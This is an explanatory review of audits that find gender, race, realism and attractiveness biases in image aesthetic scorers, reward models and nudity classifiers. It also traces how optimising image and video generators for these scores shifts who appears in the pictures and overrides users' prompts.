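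### Museum objects and paintings

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and 11 of the museum's 19 departments had none. Of the 177 works, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them. The table shows seven of the departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
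|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that it ranks art according to White, Western taste. They also suggest that it may favour flat pictures over photographs of objects, and the median scores fit this explanation better. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, scored lowest.

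No images from the department for Africa, the Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher, but only about two would have done so if they had reached that score as often as images of European sculpture and decorative art. The zero is therefore weak evidence that the predictor prefers one culture over another. A better test would compare similar flat works from different places, such as Persian and European miniatures. Even if the predictor merely favours flat pictures, a cut-off will still remove most of the art of any culture known mainly for its carvings, masks or textiles.

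The preference for realism is clearer. Taylor and colleagues rated 81,444 works from WikiArt, most of them by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. About 12 per cent of cityscapes, 5 per cent of portraits and 4 per cent of landscapes scored 6.5 or higher, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Only one of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 479 by Dalí scored that high.

Two French painters of cityscapes account for much of the first figure. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard. If WikiArt classes all of these pictures as cityscapes, only about 4 per cent of the remaining cityscapes scored that high, the same share as for landscapes.

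Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. But Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89 and Realist ones 5.87, although Impressionist brushwork looks much less photographic. The predictor may be responding more to recognisable, conventional scenes than to photographic detail.

Nude paintings were among the lowest-scoring genres, and only 3 of 1,923 scored 6.5 or higher. This complicates Taylor and colleagues' explanation for the high scores of captions about women. They link those scores to the "male gaze" in Western art, which presents women for the pleasure of male viewers.

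### Changing the person in the picture

Pictures of women and men in an existing collection also differ in clothes, setting and photographer. Counterfactual image sets are meant to remove these differences. If one picture shows a man and another shows a woman with the same pose, clothes and background, a gap between the classifier's scores for the two pictures is more likely to be due to gender.

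Abdel Magid and colleagues used three such sets to audit the models PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore uses the probability that a question-answering model outputs "yes" when the question is whether a picture shows the prompt. One of the sets, CausalFace, contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. The other two, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, show people at work and in other settings. The models scored each picture against prompts such as "A photo of a trustworthy person" and "A photo of a nurse".

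For every combination of model, image set and prompt, the researchers fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

The researchers first rescaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1. If β₂ were 0.4 for the prompt about a nurse, pictures of women would score 0.4 standard deviations higher than matching pictures of men. The last coefficient, β₃, shows whether the gender gap differs between races.

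The researchers also ranked the pictures within each matched set, with 1 for the highest score, and averaged the ranks for each race. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest, with White men above White women, and Asian people lowest. This held even for prompts such as "dishonest", so the two models did not simply associate White people with good qualities. VQAScore did show that pattern, ranking White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

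Average ranks can reveal small, consistent preferences that a comparison of raw scores could miss, but they do not show how large the differences are. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same ranks as scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The smaller gaps would matter only when a developer picks the best of several nearly identical pictures, while the larger ones could affect which pictures pass a fixed cut-off.

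Occupations produced the largest gender gaps, especially for the plain faces in CausalFace. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps named an occupation, although this depends partly on how many prompts in the full set named one. Models tended to score women's faces higher for jobs that US Bureau of Labor Statistics data show are done mostly by women, and men's faces higher for jobs done mostly by men. The pattern was lopsided, because the models still scored men higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations.

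A model could learn this pattern without anyone preferring male or female workers. Suppose women hold 80 per cent of the jobs in an occupation and 47 per cent of all jobs. A worker in that occupation is 80/47 ≈ 1.7 times as likely to be a woman as the average worker, and 20/53 ≈ 0.4 times as likely to be a man. CLIP is trained to give high similarity to pictures and captions that occur together unusually often, so the model would tend to learn such ratios from the web. When a picture shows only a face, the model has little besides the person's appearance to link the picture to a job. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and settings provide other clues.

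A photograph of a male nurse matches the prompt "A photo of a nurse" as well as one of a female nurse. A developer who uses the score to choose the best picture will still end up with fewer male nurses, even if the score reflects accurate statistics.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their images are not strict counterfactuals. Earrings, facial hair and small background details sometimes change along with race or gender. The images are also generated, so if the generator draws one group with more convincing skin or sharper eyes, a gap between groups could come from image quality.

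### Changing one attribute in a photograph

An auditor can rule out differences between pictures by editing a single picture and scoring the result. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) edited skin lightness and scored the results with LAION's aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, using the neutral prompt "a photo" for the models that need a prompt.

Xu took 210 real photographs from FairFace, a public collection of faces, and 54 faces from the image generator SDXL. Xu made the skin in each picture 5, 10 and 15 points lighter and darker on a standard lightness scale from 0 to 100, and left the rest almost unchanged. This gave seven versions of each picture, including the original.

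The fidelity index and the asymmetry are both calculated by subtracting the original's score from each edited version's score. The fidelity index is positive if changes in both directions lower the score on average. The asymmetry shows whether one direction scores higher than the other, and here a negative value means that darker versions scored higher.

Xu also tested what would happen if a developer picked the highest-scoring of four candidate images, and compared the winners' skin tone with that of random picks. The measure was the individual typology angle (ITA), a scale from dermatology:

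ITA = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π

Here L is the skin's lightness and b is its yellowness. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45 degrees, and lowering L to 60 reduces the angle to about 34 degrees. In the table, "n.s." marks results that were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Shift in chosen skin tone, generated faces | Shift in chosen skin tone, real faces |
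|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (n.s.) |
| PickScore | −0.051 (n.s.) | −0.008 (n.s.) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |

On generated faces, LAION's predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin. On real faces, the asymmetry reversed and was 6.5 times smaller, and the shift in the chosen skin tone almost disappeared. Both lighter and darker versions of the real photographs tended to score lower than the originals, with a fidelity index of 0.074 for LAION's predictor and 0.088 for PickScore.

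Xu calls this a preference for fidelity to the original image. To check whether this preference depended on skin, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin. The penalty was 0.81 times as large for LAION's predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1, so both models seem to penalise unnatural lighting wherever it occurs.

Xu applies the term "fidelity" only to LAION's predictor and PickScore, because the idea does not cover every edit or every model. LAION's predictor penalised blur about six times as much as changes in skin lightness, while PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals. ImageReward gave higher scores to photographs with shifted colours.

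Xu describes HPSv2 as practically insensitive to skin lightness because its score changes were about 90 times smaller than those of LAION's predictor. The difference may only reflect a narrower range of scores. When the models were compared by which of four images they scored highest, which does not depend on a model's scale, HPSv2 had the largest shift on real faces, towards lighter skin.

### What the edited photographs leave open

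An auditor who had tested only generated faces would have reported that LAION's predictor strongly favours dark skin. Xu attributes this result to the way SDXL renders different skin tones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because every comparison was between versions of the same picture. SDXL may, for example, make faces slightly too bright, so that darkening the skin improves the picture. The 54 generated faces also came from only three scenes, with three random starting points each, so they may not represent generated faces in general.

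The reversal is a reason to be cautious about Abdel Magid and colleagues' race rankings, because those also come from generated pictures. It does not refute them, because lightening someone's skin does not change their race. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone as a proxy for race but rejected it, partly because estimates of skin tone vary with lighting and partly because they leave out features such as hair texture.

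Xu's method also subtracts any constant difference between people's scores. Suppose a photograph of a White man scores 5.6 and drops to 5.5 after an edit, while one of a Black man scores 5.2 and drops to 5.1. Both lose 0.1 points, so the method shows no difference between them. Yet a cut-off of 5.4 would keep the White man's photograph and remove the Black man's. Xu therefore says that the results neither confirm nor refute the findings on race.

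Xu checked whether the penalties differed between the seven racial groups in FairFace. In LAION's predictor, the two most different groups seemed to differ significantly in the direction of the preference, but the largest gap among 21 pairs is likely to look significant by chance. A permutation test that compared all the groups at once found no significant difference. After correction for multiple tests, only HPSv2 differed between groups, in both the size and the direction of the penalty. With only 30 photographs per group, the tests could have missed moderate differences in the other models.

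The method also works only for attributes that an auditor can change without altering anything else in the image. Xu tried making bodies wider and narrower, but this stretched the image, and the scores correlated with the amount of distortion (−0.40) but hardly at all with body width (0.004).

Scoring real photographs taken under standard conditions would test the race rankings more directly, by showing whether they also hold for faces that were not generated. The Chicago Face Database contains such photographs, all of people who reported their own race and gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues already used it to classify the people in generated images.

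### Classifiers for sexual content

In 2023, two *Guardian* journalists tested safety classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs. Companies use these tools to find pornographic images, and some also estimate how "racy" (sexually suggestive) a picture is. Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reports that Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96 per cent and a picture of two men in underwear 14 per cent. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82 per cent confidence.

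One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested the tool on himself. His score was below 22 per cent with a bare chest, 97 per cent when he put on a bra and 99 per cent when the bra was held next to him. The same man was in all the pictures, so the bra must have caused most of the change. A tool that treats a bra as racy will mainly affect pictures of women, whether or not it responds to their faces or bodies.

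The journalists chose their own examples, so these results do not show how often the tools make such mistakes. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's initial checks did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured false alarms on a larger scale in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They tested LAION's safety classifier, the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an older neural network with the same five categories as gantman's. They used 11,106 images from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in these images. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier flagged as unsafe.

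| Classifier | Web pictures, women | Web pictures, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older five-category network | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| LAION's classifier | 18.53 | 0.66 | 5.12 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.55 | 4.11 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

LAION's classifier flagged web pictures of women 28 times as often as those of men. Removing the flagged images would reduce the share of pictures showing women from 36 to 32 per cent.

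Leu and colleagues count every flagged image as a mistake because they treat both collections as free of unsafe images. But LAION's training labels counted "sexy" images as unsafe, so the classifier may be applying LAION's rule correctly when it flags a swimsuit photograph. If the web pictures included more women than men in swimwear, the rule alone would produce a gender gap in flagged images.

It is probably not the whole explanation. LAION's classifier still flagged women more than six times as often in MSCOCO, and Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports or eating. They also hid random parts of each picture to see which parts most affected the score. LAION's classifier responded mainly to faces, and in one picture it focused on a woman's face although a man with much more exposed skin stood beside her.

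All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. LAION's classifier flagged 8.4 per cent of web pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9 per cent of those of darker-skinned people. But Leu and colleagues analysed skin tone and gender separately, so if a larger share of the lighter-skinned people were women, some of this difference would be due to gender. The darker-skinned group was also much smaller, with 1,048 images compared with 8,607.

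The researchers did not measure how many sexual images each classifier missed, partly because downloading such images raises ethical problems. A classifier that gives women higher scores may wrongly flag more images of women and miss more sexual images of men.

The amount of exposed skin differs less between men and women in nude paintings. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on nudes from WikiArt and found that two of them wrongly flagged paintings of women significantly more often than paintings of men. Poses and styles may still differ between the two groups.

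A more recent comparison, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), checked three safety classifiers against labels that two annotators had agreed on for 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker agreed with the annotators on 59.0 per cent of the images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5 per cent, and a moderation service on 89.2 per cent. A classifier with high overall agreement can still be less accurate for one gender. If half of the images showed women, a classifier that was right on 98 per cent of pictures of men and 80 per cent of pictures of women would score 89 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues compared newer safety classifiers with a diverse pool of annotators, but their comparison concerned the annotators' backgrounds, so it does not show whether accuracy differs between pictures of men and women either.

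Outsiders could repeat the gender test on newer data. *MONET* publishes the scores from one of its safety detectors for every image in the dataset, so an auditor would only need to label the people in a sample of the images.

### Labels, images or the embedding

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested to the *Guardian* that straight men had probably labelled the photographs behind the "racy" scores. Her guess is reasonable, but the tests cannot confirm it, and the training images or the pretrained model could also explain the scores.

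LAION's safety classifier could have learned its gender gap even if every training label were correct. Suppose that 80 per cent of the unsafe training images show a woman, but only 30 per cent of the safe ones do. Seeing a woman then multiplies the odds that an image is unsafe by 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7, and seeing a man multiplies them by 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.3. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat a woman's face as evidence that an image is unsafe. Adding safe images of women would weaken this association, but using more diverse annotators would not.

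The large gender gap in LAION's safety classifier probably arose mostly from its training images and labels, rather than from the CLIP embeddings it uses. Stable Diffusion's checker uses embeddings from the same version of CLIP, but has no final layer trained on labelled images. It compares each image's embedding with those of 17 unsafe concepts. Its gender gap on the web pictures was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for LAION's classifier. The two systems also use different concepts and thresholds, which may explain part of the difference.

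The evidence on reward models is more mixed. CLIP learned from captions instead of from people's choices between pictures, yet its scores also differed by race. Such a bias can therefore arise without annotators' preferences, and HPS, which started from CLIP, may have inherited some of it. But ImageReward, which started from a different pretrained model, BLIP, produced a similar ranking to HPS. Both reward models also learned from people's rankings of pictures generated from DiffusionDB prompts. The annotators, the way generators drew each group, and the web images used to train CLIP and BLIP could all have contributed.

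Developers could separate these causes by changing one at a time. To test the annotators' influence, they could have new annotators relabel the same images, then retrain the model on the same embeddings. To test the images, they could keep the annotators and instructions but balance the numbers of women and men in each category. To test the embedding, they could keep all the labels and replace CLIP with another pretrained model. All three training datasets for LAION's aesthetic predictor are public, and retraining it would take little compute because only the small model on top of CLIP needs fitting.

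## Tests of whether label bias reaches generated images

Developers use classifier scores to build image generators in two main ways. They filter training images by score, and they adjust generators to produce images that score higher. Either use can carry a bias in the labels into the generated images, but the bias may weaken in the process, and biases the generator already had may make it hard to detect.

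### What a filter does to a dataset

A filter changes the make-up of a dataset when it keeps a larger share of some groups than of others. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of images of women and men, and a safety filter keeps 86 per cent of the women and 94 per cent of the men. The share of women among the remaining images is:

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) = 47.8%

A generator learns what goes with particular words, and an overall loss of 2.2 percentage points can include a much larger loss for some of those words. Suppose a tenth of the images of each sex are beach pictures. The filter could keep only 30 per cent of the women on beaches and still keep 86 per cent of women overall. If it keeps 80 per cent of the men on beaches, women's share of the beach pictures falls from 50 to 27 per cent.

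OpenAI had this problem with DALL·E 2, whose filters for sexual and violent images removed more images of women than of men. It responded by reweighting the remaining images. In this method, a developer trains a second classifier to tell whether an image comes from the unfiltered collection or the filtered one. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of p / (1 − p) in training. In the example, an average image of a woman would count 0.5/0.478 ≈ 1.05 times and an average image of a man 0.5/0.522 ≈ 0.96 times, which restores the even split. The few remaining pictures of women on beaches would each count three times.

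Reweighting can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. If the filter removed every picture with a swimsuit, the pictures given triple weight may show women in coats on winter beaches. The generator would then produce the right number of women, dressed in the wrong clothes.

### How closely generators follow their data

A shift in the training data affects users only if the generator reproduces it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how well the training data predict the gender of people in generated images.

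The researchers first used a detection program to find the people in LAION-400M. Three vision-language models then labelled the apparent gender of a sample of these people, and the researchers trained a classifier mostly on cases where all three models agreed. They used this classifier to label about 200 million people. Two human annotators checked 648 images. They sometimes answered "unclear" where the classifier had assigned a gender, but they never chose the opposite one.

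For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues collected the captions that contained it. Of the images with those captions, they kept the ones that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw each word until they had 100 pictures of exactly one person whose gender was clear, or 500 pictures in all. They calculated the same share for the usable pictures. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. A straight line fitted to the data explained 64 per cent of the variation between words for one version and 63 per cent for the other.

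These percentages are the share of variation that a straight line explains, so a figure of 64 per cent does not mean that the data caused 64 per cent of the bias. Suppose a generator doubles every imbalance, so that a word with 60 per cent women in the data produces 70 per cent women in the pictures, and a word with 40 per cent produces 30. A straight line would then explain all of the variation, although half of each imbalance came from the generator. To predict how the pictures would change if a filter shifted the data by two points, a developer would need the slope of the line, which these percentages do not give.

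The measured data also did not exactly match the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of the larger LAION-5B, some of which they had selected with LAION's aesthetic predictor. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions went with images of non-White people.

Video generators provide a counterexample. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined videos of 42 everyday actions, such as baking and running, in WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned videos. Slightly more of the videos showed women than men. But when two generators trained on the collection made videos of these actions, ModelScope showed men in about 74 per cent and VideoCrafter-2 in about 88 per cent. Cai and colleagues think the excess of men came from the image generators on which the video generators were built. If so, correcting the dataset used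 in the latest stage of training may do little to reduce a bias that the model acquired earlier.

To isolate the effect of a filter, which none of this evidence does, a developer would have to train the same generator twice, once on the filtered images and once on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered ones.

### Optimising for a score

Most experiments on the second route take less computation because they start from a generator that is already trained. An image generator turns random noise, a large grid of random numbers, into a picture that fits the prompt. If G is the generator, ε the noise, p the prompt and R the reward model, the picture's score is R(G(ε, p), p).

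One way to raise the score is to leave the generator alone and look for better noise. ReNO, a method that two of the studies below use, does this in small steps:

new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λR]

The gradient is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, λ sets how much the reward counts, and η sets the step size. The other way is fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights until its pictures score higher on average. Unlike noise optimisation, which works on one picture at a time, fine-tuning affects every picture the generator makes afterwards.

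Optimisation can turn a slight bias in a reward model into a large change in an image. Suppose the model adds 0.02 points whenever a face looks a year younger. That difference would seldom decide whether a picture passes a cut-off, but an optimiser that takes 100 steps can gain it repeatedly, until a middle-aged woman looks like a teenager.

### Undressing and whitening

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test how the people in pictures change as the score rises. Their prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a "full body photo" of a Black man riding a bike, and combined two genders and six ethnic groups with 35 objects. They optimised the noise for each reward model in turn and compared each final picture with the initial one.

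A safety classifier sorted the pictures into four levels, and the researchers counted everything above "neutral" as sexual. With PickScore, the share of pictures counted as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 percentage points for male subjects. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but each is a difference between two rates.

Safety classifiers often flag women more readily than men, which could produce part of this gap. Comparing each picture with its earlier version removes any constant difference, but not a difference in sensitivity to undressing. If a classifier flags women for bare shoulders and men only for bare chests, the same amount of undressing will produce more flags for women. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore measured how much of the visible person was bare skin below the face, using a program that does not judge whether a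 picture is sexual. With PickScore, bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the classifier's bias cannot explain the whole result.

The users whose choices trained PickScore may well have taught it to reward bare skin. But ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, which were trained on labels from different people, also sexualised women more than men when the researchers used them with SD-Turbo, one of the generators. ImageReward's annotators had instructions to consider harmlessness.

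For the test on race, the researchers needed pictures of people from different groups, generated from prompts that mentioned no group. Generators seldom produce such variety, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that asked only for a doctor. They did this for 15 occupations, then optimised the noise for each reward model and used a program to classify the person's race before and after optimisation.

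HPS and ImageReward each turned more than 80 per cent of the pictures of Black people into pictures that the program classified as White. For all non-White people together, the figures were 89.2 per cent with HPS, 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always stayed pictures of White people. ImageReward also turned more than 39 per cent of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

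The unusual starting noise could explain some of this. Finding noise that produced an Asian doctor took hundreds of search steps, and almost any further change might return the generator to its usual White doctor. Abdel Magid and colleagues checked this by reversing the objective, so that each step lowered the score. The noise still changed, but non-White people mostly kept their race, so the direction of the reward matters. The three percentages are hard to compare with one another because the researchers gave each reward model a different weight and the models use different scales.

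The program that classified race is another possible source of error. It compared each picture's CLIP embedding with the average embedding of photographs of people who had stated their own race. If optimisation makes pictures brighter and glossier, the program may class some people as White because of the lighting. HPS is also based on CLIP, so optimising pictures for a higher HPS score could shift their embeddings in ways that mislead the program. This is less likely to explain the whole result, because ImageReward is based on a different model and had a similar effect.

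HPS and ImageReward were also the two models that ranked White people highest when the same researchers scored matched pictures, so the scoring and optimisation results agree. But all three generators in these tests were distilled, meaning their developers had trained them to imitate a slower model in far fewer steps. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test full-size generators or fine-tuning.

### From people's choices to generated videos

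Cai and colleagues traced bias through the most stages, from preference datasets through reward models to fine-tuned video generators. They first took pairs of pictures from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic that showed a man in one picture and a woman in the other, and grouped the pairs by action. Annotators chose the man more often for 18 of 26 actions in HPDv2, while users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

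Neither count is clearly different from chance. If annotators had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48 per cent of the time. Counting actions gives an action with a few pairs as much influence as one with thousands. If a caption specifies a man, choosing the man is correct, but Cai and colleagues do not describe removing such captions.

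The evidence of a preference for White people is weaker still. White people made up 43 per cent of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40 per cent in Pick-a-Pic, but the researchers did not adjust for how often each group appeared. If 43 per cent of all the images in HPDv2 showed White people, annotators who ignored ethnicity would produce the same figure.

The researchers then generated pictures of men and women of seven ethnic groups performing the 42 actions. They scored each picture against a prompt that did not mention gender, such as one about an East Asian person baking. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women. CLIP, the model HPSv2.0 started from, had scored women 0.07 higher, so training on HPDv2 shifted the scores substantially toward men.

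PickScore scored women 0.12 higher, and HPSv2.1, a newer model, scored them 0.10 higher. Cai and colleagues link PickScore's result to the choices in Pick-a-Pic, but neither model differed significantly from CLIP on average (p = 0.41 for PickScore and 0.62 for HPSv2.1). Both could have kept CLIP's slight preference for women.

The researchers then fine-tuned a version of VideoCrafter-2 with each reward model and generated ten videos per prompt with each fine-tuned model. Three vision-language models classified the gender of the person in 16 frames of every video. Their classifications correlated at 0.89 with those of human annotators on a sample of 400 videos. The table shows the results, including those for two more reward models trained on deliberately skewed labels. The paper reports the balance of men and women on a scale from −1 to 1, which the last column converts to a percentage.

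| Reward model used for tuning | Score for men minus score for women (standard deviations) | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained on labels that always prefer the man | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on labels that always prefer the woman | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case the mix of men and women in the videos shifted in the direction of the reward model's preference, but the size of the shift did not match the strength of the preference. HPSv2.1 favoured women by a gap of only 0.10, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men more than tuning with the model that strongly preferred women. Something besides the preference for women must have contributed. HPSv2.1 may reward a style or setting that the generator associates with women. The tuning also included ordinary training on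 WebVid-10M, where women slightly outnumber men in videos of these actions. Repeating the tuning without a reward model would show how much of the change came from those videos.

The opposite happened when developers tuned VideoCrafter-2 with HPSv2.1 and two other models to make T2V-Turbo-V1. The share of men in the videos rose from 88 to 92 per cent. The other two models may have outweighed HPSv2.1. Either way, knowing which group a reward model favours is not enough to predict who will appear in the videos.

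### Labels reversed on purpose

The last two rows of the table come from the most direct test of whether labels matter. Cai and colleagues formed 2.94 million pairs from their generated pictures, each pairing a man with a woman of the same ethnicity performing the same action. In one dataset they labelled the man as preferred in every pair, and in the other the woman. They added the same 537,660 pairs without faces to both datasets, trained a reward model on each, and used each model to tune the same generator.

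The pictures, the prompts, the starting model and the training method were the same in both cases, so the reversed labels must have caused nearly all of the difference between 98 and 65 per cent men. The researchers assigned these labels themselves, however, and no real group of annotators is so one-sided. Under the usual formula for reward models, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the first picture. If one pool chose the man 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent, the gaps would be:

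ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ +0.20

ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

If the man always wins, the formula sets no limit on the gap, which keeps growing as long as training continues. The experiment shows that label bias can reach a generator, but two realistic pools would probably lead to much more similar videos.

Even when the woman won every comparison, about two thirds of the videos still showed men. These labels were more extreme than any annotators would give, yet they did not remove the generator's original bias. Cai and colleagues recommend such counter-biased labels to correct a biased generator. They also argue that a neutral reward model would only reinforce the imbalance, but they did not test one, and the large effect of the nearly neutral HPSv2.1 is a reason to doubt this claim.

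### A change in ethnicity that disappears

The paper also reports that tuning with HPSv2.0 greatly reduced the over-representation of White people when the prompt named no ethnicity. This result comes from a change in how representation was measured. The measure subtracts an equal share from each group's share of the videos. With seven ethnic groups, the equal share is 14.3 per cent, so the lowest possible score is −0.143, but Middle Eastern people score −0.367 after tuning.

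The figures are consistent only if the equal share depends on how many groups appeared in the videos. It was 25 per cent before tuning, when four groups appeared, and 50 per cent after tuning with HPSv2.0, when only two did. On this reading, White people appeared in 374 of the 420 videos before tuning, 364 after tuning with HPSv2.0, 390 after HPSv2.1 and 371 after PickScore. Tuning therefore had little effect on the share of White people, which was about 89 per cent beforehand.

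In Abdel Magid and colleagues' study, by contrast, HPS turned most non-White people White. They started from deliberately diverse pictures, whereas a generator that already draws White people in nine videos out of ten has little room to become more biased. The reward models may also have behaved differently. On Cai and colleagues' test pictures, HPSv2.0 gave White people slightly lower scores than other groups, but in the other study's matched pictures HPS ranked them highest. The results of auditing a reward model with one set of pictures and prompts may not hold for another set.

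### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues found that people rank faces they find attractive higher, even when judging image quality, and then looked for the same tendency in reward models. They took 100 photographs of celebrities and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They then used the reward models to score the resulting 16,000 pictures with the neutral prompt "a photo of a face".

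For four of the five models trained on people's preferences, "attractive" correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it was 0.30, behind narrow eyes, necklaces and bushy eyebrows. Several of the preference models started from CLIP, but "attractive" was not among CLIP's five strongest attributes, which suggests that these models acquired the bias from the preference data.

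Making a face more attractive with an editing program may also smooth its skin or sharpen the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the models trained on real photographs as well as generated ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections, which corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Picture quality could still account for some of this correlation, because attractive celebrities may have better photographers.

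LAION's aesthetic predictor suggests that a model trained on people's ratings does not necessarily favour attractive faces. "Attractive" was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with its scores. Those five included blond hair, earrings and moustaches, the last with a negative correlation. Mannering and colleagues treat the predictor as a control that did not learn from human preferences, but it was trained on people's ratings. Most of these ratings came from photography contests, where votes may have had little to do with whether a face was pretty.

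The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The predictor's fifth-strongest correlation was 0.31 in size, so its correlation with "attractive" could be of any size up to 0.31. That limit is slightly above ImageReward's 0.30, which Mannering and colleagues count as a bias.

### When the score overrides the prompt

To test whether the bias affects generated faces, Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a small face generator with PickScore. After each of three rounds of training, they generated 5,000 pictures and estimated the attractiveness of the faces with a model trained on people's ratings of photographs. The estimates rose during training, and the faces became younger and more often female. The small generator also turned many non-White faces White.

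Another test used ReNO and HPSv2.1 with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The generator PixArt-α could follow this prompt, and before optimisation its faces had an average estimated attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation, the average was 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as its faces became more attractive, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account and should give a lower score to a face that ignores it. The score may have risen partly because the generator had made faces unattractive by distorting them, and the optimiser repaired the distortions. That would not help a user who wanted an ordinary, plain face.

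In a smaller test with 300 pictures and three prompts, faces became more attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. Sixty-one faces changed from male to female, and three changed the other way. By contrast, when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures of people at work for ImageReward, many women changed into men. Reward models differ in the direction of their gender bias, so replacing one with another may change the people in the pictures.

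Guo and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in a position paper, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. As Mannering and colleagues summarise it, reward models give lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative emotions, so optimising for those scores makes it harder for users to get deliberately unattractive or disturbing pictures. In the WikiArt audit, LAION's predictor likewise gave no abstract painting a high score.

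When a prompt leaves the style open, as "a house by a lake" does, a developer can reasonably argue that some default taste is unavoidable and that most people want a pleasant picture. That argument doesn't apply when someone asks for a grim charcoal drawing of a house by a lake. If a reward model makes that drawing prettier, it replaces the user's stated preference with the average preference of its annotators.

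### Correcting the score

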